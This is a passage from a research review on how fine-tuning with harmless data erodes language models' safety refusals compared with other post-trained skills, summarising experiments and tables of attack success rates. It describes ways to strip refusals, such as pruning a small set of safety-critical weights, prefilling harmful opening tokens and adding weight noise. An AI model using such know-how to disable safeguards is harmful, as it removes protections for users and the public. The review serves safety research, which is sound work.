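A repair that restored some of the weights to their original values widened the gap to 42.6 points, with almost no loss on HotpotQA. Much of the damage must have been in the fifth of the weights that the repair changed. But restoring old weights would bring back the old behaviour whether or not any of it had survived fine-tuning.

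Training for abstention from the start has a similar drawback. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports raising one small model's correct abstentions from 35.7 to 89.3 percent, but the model then attempted only 43.6 percent of answerable questions. It was about as accurate as before on the ones it attempted.

### Refusal and abstention in the same run

No published experiment appears to track refusal together with either calibration or abstention during the same harmless fine-tuning run. The closest, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), measured abstention throughout the supervised training of four models with one to seven billion parameters. The researchers picked out the 2.5 percent of training examples that most influenced abstention and rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage it. This moved abstention in the intended direction in every model, and much further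 than rewriting random examples did. Deleting the influential examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects.

Luo and colleagues found the same contrast for safety refusals, so both behaviours respond more to the content of a few examples than to the weight those examples are given. But they tested edits to instruction data, not whether harmless data weakens an existing behaviour, and their result doesn't show which behaviour would weaken first.

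## The steps and learning rates at which each behaviour gives way

If some amount of fine-tuning removed a model's refusals but left its other post-trained behaviours intact, safety would clearly be more fragile than those behaviours. To look for that amount, researchers have to vary the number of steps or the learning rate, and test both refusals and another skill at each setting. Most experiments have either varied the training or tested a second skill, but not both.

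### How forgetting grows with training

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) fitted a formula to forgetting in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each run fine-tuned the model with LoRA for 260 steps in batches of 32, either on OpenOrca (instructions answered by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) or on news articles from September 2023. The runs used six LoRA ranks from 8 to 256, which gave about 20 million to 640 million trainable parameters.

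Forgetting here means the average of −log p on encyclopedia text, where p is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the next word the original model would have predicted. It starts above zero, because even the original model isn't certain of its own predictions. With P numbers trained and N steps, the fitted curve is a shifted power law:

forgetting = s − c × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ

The other letters are constants. As P or N grows, the bracket shrinks and forgetting rises towards a ceiling near s. With the constants for OpenOrca, forgetting at rank 8 is about 0.71 after 50 steps, 0.80 after 100 and 0.86 after 200, so each further step adds less forgetting than the one before. Rank matters much less, since going from rank 8 to rank 256 raises forgetting at step 260 only from 0.87 to 0.92.

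The curve fits well (R² of 0.96 for OpenOrca and 0.98 for news). Kalajdzievski also found that forgetting rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell, and concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters avoids it. That conclusion is too strong, because the linear fit explained only 19 percent of the variation when the comparison included other methods, such as training only the top three layers. The formula also doesn't include the learning rate.

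Two further tests help show which behaviours went first, which an average over encyclopedia text can't do. After 200 steps on OpenOrca, accuracy on hard school science questions (ARC) had fallen from 54.1 to 52.0 percent, a retained share of 0.93. Kalajdzievski read replies to 50 harmful AdvBench requests and found that the original model refused 32, while the rank-8 model trained on OpenOrca refused 16, a retained share of 0.5 with a floor of zero.

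The same number of steps harmed refusals more than science when the model was trained on OpenOrca, but harmed science more when it was trained on news articles. The model trained on news articles still refused 24 of the 50 requests, while its science score fell substantially. OpenOrca gives practice in reasoning and following instructions, which news articles don't, and this may explain the difference. Fifty requests is a small sample, though, and the printed examples begin the model's reply with "Sure, here is", which makes refusing harder and may explain why the original model refused only 32.

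### Settings that keep refusals

The ablation by Qi and colleagues had already linked high learning rates and small batches to more harmful replies. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported safety loss comes from poor choices of such training settings. They lowered the learning rate, enlarged the batches and accumulated gradients over several batches before each update, then trained for more epochs to make up for slower learning. The table compares percentages for their default and best-tuned runs on Dolly. The harmless prompts are worded like attempts to trick the model, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods.

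| Model | AdvBench ASR: default | AdvBench ASR: tuned | Harmless prompts: default | Harmless prompts: tuned | TruthfulQA: default | TruthfulQA: tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0 | 4.6 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 32.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5 | 13.3 | 88.6 | 80.0 | 32.5 | 42.6 |
| Phi-3 | 49.0 | 18.3 | 82.9 | 77.6 | 37.3 | 40.6 |

Tuning lowered each model's score on harmless prompts by 5 to 9 points, so some of the safety it preserved was probably a general readiness to refuse. But TruthfulQA scores also rose, so gentler training apparently protected more than refusals. We would expect this if the same forgetting damages several behaviours.

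Kim and colleagues' default setting was a harsh baseline, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 8 on each of two processors. They describe it as the setting that Qi and colleagues used, but Qi and colleagues' main 2023 runs used batches of 128.

Kim and colleagues used MT-Bench, a ten-point test of open-ended replies, to check that tuning hadn't simply prevented learning. Llama's score rose from 4.46 to 4.89 on Dolly and fell from 4.98 to 4.67 on Alpaca, where ASR dropped from 18.5 to 8.1 percent. These differences in score mean little, because the paper reports two scores for the default Dolly run, 3.88 and 4.46, with the same ASR.

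How low the scores are may matter more than the differences between them. They are close to the Alpaca-only model's 4.53 in the 2023 experiments and well below Llama-2-13b-chat's 6.65. This suggests that in the default runs the model had lost most of its conversational advantage while still giving harmful replies to fewer than one in five AdvBench requests. The comparison is rough because the judge and the model size both differ.

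The choice of data again made a large difference. Training on 15,000 OpenOrca examples left the attack success rate at zero, whereas Kalajdzievski found that refusals halved after training on the same collection. Differences between the tests probably explain part of this gap. Kim and colleagues counted a reply as safe if it contained any phrase on a list that includes "As an" and "illegal", and the long explanations that OpenOrca teaches are more likely to contain one by accident.

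In their purest test of dose, they did no training and instead added random noise to the weights, raising its standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.006. At 0.004 refusals had disappeared, while the MT-Bench score was declining only slowly. Some amount of random damage could therefore remove this model's refusals and leave much of its other ability intact. Phrase matching may exaggerate the contrast, because it also counts garbled replies as harmful. In the noise tests described earlier, Chen, Wei and colleagues found refusals as robust as basic language ability in two newer models out of three.

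### When longer training looks safer

At a low learning rate, Kim and colleagues saw ASR fall from 15.6 to 8.6 percent as the number of epochs increased. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports a similar pattern across a much larger set of runs. These runs cover four Llama and Qwen models, five harmless datasets and four LoRA settings (rank 16 or 64, applied to some or all layers), with a fixed learning rate of 0.0002 and a test after each of five epochs.

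Harmful replies generally became more common in the first two epochs and then rarer, while accuracy on the new task kept rising. Before training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.9 percent in mathematics and gave harmful replies to 5.1 percent of unsafe prompts. At its most accurate checkpoint, these figures were 68.5 and 6.9 percent. A developer who picks the most accurate checkpoint will usually pick a late one, and may therefore avoid the worst of the safety loss.

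The cause of the recovery is unknown, and for one model, two judges gave conflicting results on whether it happened. As Llama-3.2-1B was trained further, Llama Guard flagged fewer of its replies as harmful, but a second judge, which looks for compliance, detected more of it. The tests also began late. One epoch of the mathematics data takes about 470 steps, whereas Guo and colleagues had seen refusals collapse within 25 steps, so safety may often fall fastest before the first checkpoint that anyone tests.

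### Instruction following at high and low learning rates

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and tested instruction following, but not refusals. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B on facts about invented authors, on chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician, for up to five epochs at learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001. The table shows changes in points. "Standard" is the run that learned the new task best, and "Low" is the run with the highest learning rate that kept average forgetting under 2 points on validation tests.

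| Task | Model | IFEval: standard | MMLU: standard | IFEval: low | MMLU: low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors | Qwen | −9.4 | −19.6 | +3.1 | −3.2 |
| Authors | Llama | −21.7 | −3.6 | −6.2 | +0.9 |
| Chemistry | Qwen | −17.6 | −17.3 | +4.9 | +3.1 |
| Chemistry | Llama | −23.3 | −5.2 | −5.2 | +1.1 |
| Galician | Qwen | −25.1 | −10.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Galician | Llama | −16.7 | −4.2 | −4.1 | +0.4 |

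At the standard learning rate, IFEval scores fell further than scores on any of the three multiple-choice tests in every case but one of the six, Qwen trained on authors. Part of the drop came from shorter replies, as in *InstructReplay*. In the Qwen run on authors, the average IFEval answer shrank from 1,721 characters to 572.

The low learning rates were chosen to limit average forgetting, so the small average losses prove nothing, but the differences between skills are still informative. Llama lost 4 to 6 points on IFEval in all three tasks while its MMLU score rose slightly. Its instruction following had begun to weaken under fine-tuning that left its exam knowledge intact, much as refusals did in the LoRA runs by Guo and colleagues on safety-trained Llama models. Qwen showed no such pattern.

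Some of these figures are imprecise. In Llama's Galician runs, the IFEval changes for all ten training methods are close to multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that the test used as few as 24 prompts. A drop of 4.1 points would then correspond to a single prompt.

Low rates had a price. Llama's accuracy on the invented authors was 52.8 percent before training, 83.3 percent after standard training and 69.5 percent at the low rate. Prashant and colleagues avoided most of that cost by changing the rate during the run. They start from a limit on how far one step can raise the loss on old tasks:

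rise in old loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of new data, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. In plain gradient descent, the length of a step is η times the size of the gradient. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answers, and a standard inequality limits that gap to a multiple of √L. So if the loss is 4 early on and 1 later, an early step can do about twice as much damage at the same learning rate.

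Their method, FINCH, sets η in proportion to 1/√L, so the rate starts low and rises as the model learns. IFEval scores fell by 0.4 points on average over the six cases, compared with 19.0 with standard training, and the models learned the new tasks about as well. The proof doesn't fully explain this, because the experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam, which largely cancels out the size of the gradient. But the result suggests that early steps at a high rate cause much of the damage to instruction following. That would fit the finding by Wang, Si and colleagues that models pick up answer format first.

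After Qwen learned about the authors with FINCH, its IFEval score was half a point higher than before, but its stated confidence was less reliable. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), worsened by 9.1 points with FINCH and by 14.7 with standard training. So an amount of fine-tuning that spares instruction following can still make stated confidence less reliable, although wrong answers also raise the Brier score, and the model's accuracy on the same test had dropped by 2.6 points.

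### A toy model in which refusal lasted longer

In a small 2026 experiment, an independent researcher taught a tiny transformer an ordinary task and a refusal behaviour, then trained it on an unrelated third task and tracked both. The researcher did this three times. The ordinary skill fell below 90 percent accuracy between steps 10 and 20, while the refusal lasted 210, 300 and 2,000 steps in the three runs.

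This is direct but weak evidence against the idea that refusals must be lost first. The refusal was a simple artificial rule that the model had learned very firmly. Its margin over compliance began at about 10, a refusal probability above 99.99 percent, and its gradient was about 300 times smaller than the ordinary skill's. The order of collapse may therefore reflect only how thoroughly the model had learned each behaviour. The ordinary skill also counted as lost at 90 percent accuracy, whereas the refusal counted as lost only when it switched off.

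The margin shrank smoothly in every run, halving every 40 to 150 steps. In a further test where the third task used a separate vocabulary, the ordinary skill fell just as fast, but two of the three models were still refusing when the runs ended. Their refusal scores showed no change, even though the margin had shrunk by about 36 percent.

### How pass-or-fail scores distort the timing

A model's refusal rate can stay high while its preference for refusing weakens. If the model prefers refusing to complying by a margin of m in log-odds, it refuses with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). If m starts at 10 and halves every 100 steps, the model refuses 99.3 percent of the time at step 100, 92.4 percent at step 200 and 77.7 percent at step 300. The first hundred steps remove half the margin but lower the refusal rate by less than one point. The third hundred remove only an eighth of the original margin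 but lower the rate by nearly 15 points. A researcher who saw only the refusal rates would therefore think most of the damage happened later than it did.

The distortion is worse if the model always picks the likelier option, because it then refuses every time until the margin crosses zero and never refuses after that. When the margin drifts slowly near zero, a tiny difference between runs can move the crossing by hundreds of steps, which may be why the toy refusals lasted anywhere from 210 to 2,000 steps.

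Strict format tests can also make a gradual loss look abrupt. If a reply passes only when all 20 tokens are correct, and the chance of getting each one right falls from 99 to 95 percent, the pass rate drops from 82 to 36 percent. Instruction following could then appear to collapse before refusals even if fine-tuning had damaged both equally.

Averages can also mislead because gains can hide losses, so Harmon and colleagues count the two separately. Kalajdzievski's OpenOrca model answered 32.8 percent of the science questions differently from the original model, although its score barely changed. Some of those changes swapped one wrong answer for another, so at most about 17 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and about 15 percent from wrong to right. Neither fine-tuned model refused a request that the original had answered, so no gains offset the lost refusals. This may explain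 part of the contrast with science.

A fairer test would track the probability of a refusal and the probability of a correctly formatted answer from the first few steps. The table below shows what the main experiments measured instead. When a row includes both a safety score and a score for another skill, the second score is usually for an exam, a mathematics test or conversation, and no row pairs refusals with IFEval. The row for *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* gives a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. Arrows point from the value before fine-tuning to the value after it.

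| Study | Model and method | Learning rate | Steps | Safety loss | Loss of the other skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, full | 0.00002 | About 390 | Harmful replies 0.3 → 16.1% | Not measured |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's service | Not public | One epoch | Harmful replies 5.5 → 31.8% | MT-Bench 8.00 → 6.68 |
| *TRACE* | Llama-2-7B-Chat, full | 0.00001 | About 1,100 | More harmful on 2% of prompts | GSM8K 26.1 → 3.5% |
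| Kalajdzievski | Llama-2-7B-Chat, LoRA | Not given | 200 to 260 | Refusals 32 → 16 of 50 | ARC 54.1 → 52.0% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat, full, default | 0.00002 | About 900 per epoch | ASR 16.0% afterwards | MT-Bench 4.46 afterwards |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.00005 | 25 | ASR 6.2 → 75.4% | MMLU 68.6 → 55.0% |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.00005 | 1,250 | ASR 6.2 → 71.2% | MMLU 68.6 → 28.0% |
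| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, full | 0.00005 | 25 | ASR 7.3 → 63.6% | MMLU 74.3 → 69.7% |
| *Distinct Mechanism* | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.0005 | One epoch | Harmfulness 0.30 afterwards | Not measured |
| *Safety Measurements* | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA, mathematics | 0.0002 | Up to about 2,340 | Harmful replies 5.1 → 6.9% | Not measured |
| *InstructReplay* | SmolLM3-3B, full, biomedicine | 0.00001 | 300 | Not measured | IFEval 70.8 → 9.2% |
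| Prashant and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, full, authors | Best of 0.000005 to 0.0001 | Up to five epochs | Not measured | IFEval −21.7 points, MMLU −3.6 |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 0.00001 | Not given | Not measured | Abstention 4.7 to 15.2% afterwards |
| Toy experiment | Tiny transformer | Not given | Up to 2,000 | Refusal lost at step 210, 300 or 2,000 | Ordinary skill below 90% by step 20 |

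## Why refusals might go first, and whether the reason is peculiar to safety

Refusals eroded before other skills in some experiments and after them in others. There are two main explanations of why they erode at all. One, the thinness explanation, is that refusals depend on only a few output tokens, a few weights or a few sensitive directions, fewer than other skills do, so a small change breaks them. If so, refusals should erode first whenever the fine-tuning data exercises neither refusals nor the comparison skill.

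According to the omission explanation, fine-tuning erodes whatever its data leave out. Ordinary instruction data contain no refusals, just as a dataset of short factual answers contains no long replies. If this is right, which skills erode first should depend on the data, and any skill missing from the data should erode about as fast as refusals. Both explanations could be partly true, since omission might make many behaviours vulnerable while thinness determines which erodes first.

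### Refusal in the first few tokens

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful reply h to a request x is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂ | x, h₁) × π(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) × …

Safety training can make this product very small by lowering the first factor alone. Qi, Panda and colleagues call the result shallow safety alignment. They compared the next-token probabilities of chat models with those of their pretrained versions at each position in harmful replies to the HEx-PHI requests. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

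The researchers trace this to how developers train refusals. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start by complying. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with an apology almost never produces the harmful continuation that would be penalized. The later tokens therefore get little safety training. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 42.1 percent of the time.

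To test whether shifts in the opening tokens cause the loss of safety during harmless fine-tuning, they restricted how far training could change those tokens. Their method multiplies the usual gradient for each token by

w = 2 / (1 + (p / p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for the training token and p is the current model's. At the start p = p₀, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. Once a token has become ten times as likely, w is 0.02 if β is 2 but 0.89 if β is 0.1. The experiments used a β of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so training soon put little weight on the opening tokens.

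Ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of chat messages with summaries, raised Llama's attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. When fine-tuning limited changes to the first few tokens of the response, ASR reached only 3.2 percent, and the model summarised nearly as well. On a database-query task, the final ASR was 15.4 percent without this restriction and 3.2 percent with it. These results are good evidence that changes to the first few tokens cause much of Llama's loss of safety.

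But shallow refusals don't always break. Gemma's safety training was also concentrated in the opening tokens, and the model began 96.7 percent of its replies to HEx-PHI with "I am unable". Ordinary fine-tuning on the same tasks and on school mathematics still left its attack success rate below 3 percent, compared with 1.8 percent before.

Shallowness also occurs outside safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, who found that the differences between pretrained and post-trained models shrink over the course of a reply on other tasks too. Refusal may differ from other skills because more depends on how the reply opens. A reply that opens with an apology usually stays harmless, whereas a model can break a length limit or a JSON format at any point.

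How far into a reply safety training reaches also depends on the training method. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama on 256 examples in which a refusal could begin after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When they then started the model's reply with five harmful tokens, it gave a harmful reply only 2.8 percent of the time, and it lost less safety when later fine-tuned on harmless data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens compared with standard preference training, with large gains well past the opening of the reply. So if refusals are shallow, that is partly because of how developers usually train them.

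### Three percent of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for thinness in the weights of Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight W by

importance = average of |W × ∂L/∂W|

where L is the loss on a set of example replies. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. They computed it once on refusals and once on ordinary instructions, then selected weights that ranked high for refusals but not for instructions. Removing these weights, less than 3 percent of the total, raised the ASR from zero to over 90 percent. Average accuracy on six knowledge and reasoning tests stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent originally.

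That loss of accuracy is larger than it looks, because guessing would score about 37.5 percent on average across the six tests. A model at 50 percent has kept only 61 percent of its original margin above chance. A second method, which removes a few directions from each weight matrix instead of single weights, separates safety from accuracy more cleanly. One such edit raised the ASR to 71 percent while accuracy stayed at 58 percent.

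Refusals can therefore be removed with little damage to exam performance. But Wei and colleagues picked the weights because they mattered for refusals and not for ordinary instructions. The same search might find an equally small set for writing in JSON or admitting ignorance, but they didn't try it. They tested ability with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, and scores on such questions also held up well when fine-tuning ruined instruction following. Much of what produces a refusal must be shared with other abilities, because accuracy fell to about 35 percent, roughly chance, when they removed the weights most important for refusals without sparing those that ordinary instructions need.

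Their fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence against the thinness explanation. If harmless training breaks refusals by overwriting a few critical weights, freezing those weights should prevent the loss. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on Alpaca with different shares of the model's weights frozen, starting with those most important for safety.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
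| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped after fine-tuning on 10 examples but hardly at all after 100. Wei et al. suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the safety mechanism, which would fit Guo et al.'s evidence that a tendency to refuse remains but is outweighed by a tendency to comply. The attack success rates are probably inflated, since the test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Using a strict judge, He et al. found a rate of only 13.0 percent for the same model after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples.

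### Updates that curve towards safety

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why harmless training damages safety. It argues that training can start out at right angles to the directions in weight space that safety is sensitive to and then curve into them. The damage needs explaining because, if safety depends on a few directions among billions, an unrelated update should almost always change the weights very little along them. A random change to n weights puts only about d/n of its squared length into any given d directions, which is one part in ten million for 100 directions in a model with a billion weights.

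Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights θ₀, and ∇g its matrix of second derivatives. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t g + ½ t² (∇g) g

The first term is the initial direction, which may have no component along the sensitive directions. The second term describes how that direction changes as the weights move, and it can point towards the sensitive directions.

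Fine-tuning can damage safety even if its first steps leave safety unchanged, as an invented model with two weights, a and b, shows. Safety depends only on b, and the safety loss is ½λb². The fine-tuning loss is −a + cab, where c links the two weights. Training starts at a = b = 0, where the gradient is (−1, 0), so at first only a changes. After training for time t, a has grown to about t, which makes the gradient for b about ct and pushes b down to about −½ct². The safety loss is then about λc²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

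Springer and colleagues prove a general version, in which the loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of t early in training. The proof has three conditions: sensitivity must be concentrated in a few directions, the initial gradient must have almost no component along them, and the curvature of the new task must bend the training path towards them. Safety loss is inevitable only if all three hold. Springer and colleagues tested only the first condition directly, because measuring how the path bends takes too much computation.

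That test is also weaker than it looks, because it estimated sensitivity from 100 safe replies, projected into 4,096 dimensions. If each reply contributed one gradient, the matrix could have at most 100 sensitive directions for any model. The steep decline among the largest values is still informative, but the test measured it only for safety.

Springer and colleagues state their theorem for any "skill", including factual accuracy, not just for safety. It would therefore explain why refusals go first only if refusals were more sensitive than other skills, or if training on harmless tasks bent more strongly towards changes that affect them. Guo and colleagues found that sensitivity was more concentrated for refusals than for science answers, but the repetitive wording of refusals could produce that difference.

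Their fine-tuning results don't show inevitable damage either. The table gives average harmfulness on AdvBench, from 1 to 5, after training on harmless data.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B: LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B: full | Llama-3.2-3B: LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B: full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
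| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

They write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the Llama runs with LoRA left it unchanged. Under full fine-tuning, a score measuring how far each update moved along the sensitive directions generally separated harmful datasets from harmless ones, but under LoRA the score didn't track harmfulness.

### Loss that depends on the prompt format

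*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* offers evidence that better fits the omission explanation. Its experiments varied the prompt templates used in training and testing independently. If fine-tuning simply broke a thin safety mechanism, safety should fall by a similar amount under every template.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat with three of the five templates, after training on school mathematics. Each entry gives two percentages separated by a slash. The first is the ASR on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 requests chosen from categories where fine-tuned models tend to fail, and the second is accuracy in mathematics.

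| Training template | Tested with plain chat | Tested with Alpaca wording | Tested with safety prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 2.8 / 20.3 | 4.8 / 20.6 | 0.0 / 6.5 |
| Plain chat | 11.0 / 33.4 | 20.5 / 24.7 | 1.1 / 30.0 |
| Alpaca wording | 8.1 / 15.6 | 46.4 / 33.1 | 1.0 / 21.8 |
| Safety prompt | 6.8 / 31.6 | 18.9 / 31.0 | 18.1 / 33.5 |

Each column uses a single test template, and in every column the attack success rate is highest when the model was trained with that same template. The contrast is largest for the safety prompt. When it was used at test time, the attack success rate was about 1 percent for models trained with other templates and 18.1 percent for the model trained with the safety prompt.

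The mathematics scores, which *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* treats mainly as a matter of preserving usefulness, follow the same pattern. Accuracy is highest in each column when the templates match. A model trained with the Alpaca wording got worse at mathematics under the plain chat template, falling from 20.3 to 15.6 percent. Fine-tuning evidently ties much of what it changes to the format of its data, and because this applies to gained skills as well as lost refusals, it isn't peculiar to safety.

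It can't be the whole explanation, since ASR also rose under templates the model hadn't trained with, but a further experiment supports it. Mixing refusals into the mathematics data brought ASR on the standard tests close to zero. The researchers then wrote 100 harmful requests in the style of mathematics problems. The original model refused nearly all of them. The added refusals didn't cover requests like these, which resembled the new data, and the fine-tuned model complied with many of them.

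If the omission explanation also applies to instruction following, a model's IFEval score should also be lowest when the test template matches the one used in training. This would be easy to check.

### When safety data resemble the new data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that safety training tended to be less durable when its examples resembled the later fine-tuning data. The omission explanation might suggest the opposite, because the model would keep practising something similar. The researchers trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on instruction data and different amounts of safety data, then fine-tuned it on Alpaca or SAMSum. For each task, they selected the safety examples whose internal representations were most or least similar to those of the task's data. The table gives the ASR in percent.

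| Safety data | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| 1,000, most similar | 21.7 | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| 1,000, random | 21.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| 1,000, least similar | 21.3 | 45.3 | 47.7 |
| 5,000, most similar | 7.0 | 44.7 | 39.0 |
| 5,000, random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| 5,000, least similar | 6.7 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| All 7,700 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 |

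Among sets of the same size, the least similar examples always gave the most durable safety, but their advantage over the most similar examples was a modest 3 to 7 points. One random set did worse than both. The 10.33-point reduction in the paper's abstract matches a comparison in which the fine-tuning data also included new safety examples.

Even so, a model that has learned to refuse requests resembling its later training data then sees similar inputs paired with helpful answers. The new data teach it to answer such requests, as well as leaving out examples of refusal. Shen and colleagues' models stopped abstaining in much the same way, when training supplied confident answers to the kind of question they had previously declined. The omission explanation therefore needs refining. A behaviour is most at risk when the new data resemble the situations that call for it but show a different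 response.

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the ASR of the model with no safety training fell from 63.3 to 55.3 percent, while that of the model with the most safety training rose from 3.3 to 32.3 percent. This looks more like forgetting than learning to comply with everything, which should have made the first model more harmful too. However, a decline in the quality of harmful answers, or a few refusals left in Alpaca, could also explain the first model's fall.

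That row also includes a measured baseline for refusal, a model trained with no safety data. Before fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model with all the safety data had an attack success rate 60 points below that baseline. Afterwards, its rate was still 31 points below the original baseline, so it kept 0.52 of the reduction. Its general utility score fell from 6.68 to 5.96. Utility would have lost a larger share of its gain than refusal did only if a model without instruction tuning scored above about 5.2, which seems unlikely. But every Alpaca example trains instruction following, so both explanations predict that refusal would lose more here.

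### Small datasets and elastic models

Another possibility is that refusals fade because they come from less data. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat a language model as a compressor of its training data, since predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. They prove that when a small new dataset is added, the model's compression of each older dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to that older dataset's size. If a model has learned from a million instruction examples and 10,000 refusals, the new data should disturb the refusals about 100 times as much as the instruction-following. They call this tendency to return to behaviour learned from larger datasets "elasticity", and compare it to springs in a row, where the weakest stretches furthest.

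This is a form of thinness, but it isn't peculiar to safety, because any behaviour learned from few examples should be equally fragile. The theorem also describes a model trained on all the datasets together, so it leaves out the order of training, which matters in ordinary forgetting.

Hsiung and colleagues found an effect in the predicted direction, but smaller than predicted. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the three models trained with 1,000 safety examples retained an average of 32% of their safety, compared with 38% for those with 5,000 and 52% for those with all 7,700. Nearly eight times as much safety data therefore reduced the average loss from 68% to 48%, far short of an eightfold reduction. Guo and colleagues likewise found that about 40 times as many refusals gave only modest protection.

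Ji and colleagues tested elasticity on other traits as well as safety. They saved three successive copies of a model during instruction tuning, then trained later copies on replies from earlier ones, and earlier copies on replies from later ones. Moving back towards the pretrained model gave a lower training loss than moving forward in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. The loss averaged 16 percent lower for Alpaca, 10 percent lower for truthful answers and 5 percent lower for safety data. If this measures the pull of pretraining, the pull was weakest for safety. But the earlier copies may have written more predictable text, which would also lower the loss.

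In their other experiment, models learned either to write positive film reviews or to give safe replies, and were then trained to do the opposite. In both cases, models that had trained on more examples of the first behaviour lost it faster when the reversal began. Film-review sentiment has nothing to do with refusal, so the result is evidence for a general process. However, the later data directly contradicted the earlier behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how either trait would fare under unrelated training.

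### What early training undoes

In their experiment with invented biographies, Zheng and colleagues also measured the angles between weight changes at different stages of training to see why the model so quickly lost the use of facts it still held about a first group of people. The first 150 steps of training on a second group changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had, and largely undid its effect. Later steps, as the model learned the new facts, changed the weights in quite different directions. Freezing the lowest layers raised final accuracy on the first group from 11 to 44 percent, while the best other method that stored no old data reached 22 percent.

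None of this involves safety, but it fits the pattern that Guo and colleagues propose for refusals, in which the model's use of something it still knows collapses early. It also counts against the simplest version of the omission explanation, because the new data still included question answering. The second group's questions had the same form and covered the same six facts about each person. Leaving out the people in the first group was enough to cause the collapse.

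General remedies for forgetting offer another test. Learning without Forgetting is more informative than replay, because it stores no safety examples. In the version tested in *Unforgotten Safety*, the training loss is

loss = loss on the new task + β × average ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

h(x) is the model's last internal state for an input x, and h₀(x) is that state before fine-tuning. Every x comes from the new task, so the method uses no harmful requests. The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning of a safety-trained Llama-2 model, with all figures in percentages.

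| New task | ASR: ordinary | ASR: Learning without Forgetting | Task score: ordinary | Task score: Learning without Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 66.0 | 2.7 | 24.8 | 20.4 |
| Sentiment | 6.2 | 2.1 | 95.4 | 94.5 |
| Python code | 46.4 | 4.3 | 20.7 | 18.9 |

Keeping the model's internal state steady on mathematics problems was enough to keep it refusing harmful requests. This strongly supports a general cause, since the method does not target refusal. The model learned less mathematics, which may account for some of the protection, but learning fell only slightly on sentiment and code tasks. The method also did not simply make models refuse everything. In related runs where a tenth of the data was harmful, the mathematics model refused only 3.0 percent of harmless requests that sounded alarming.

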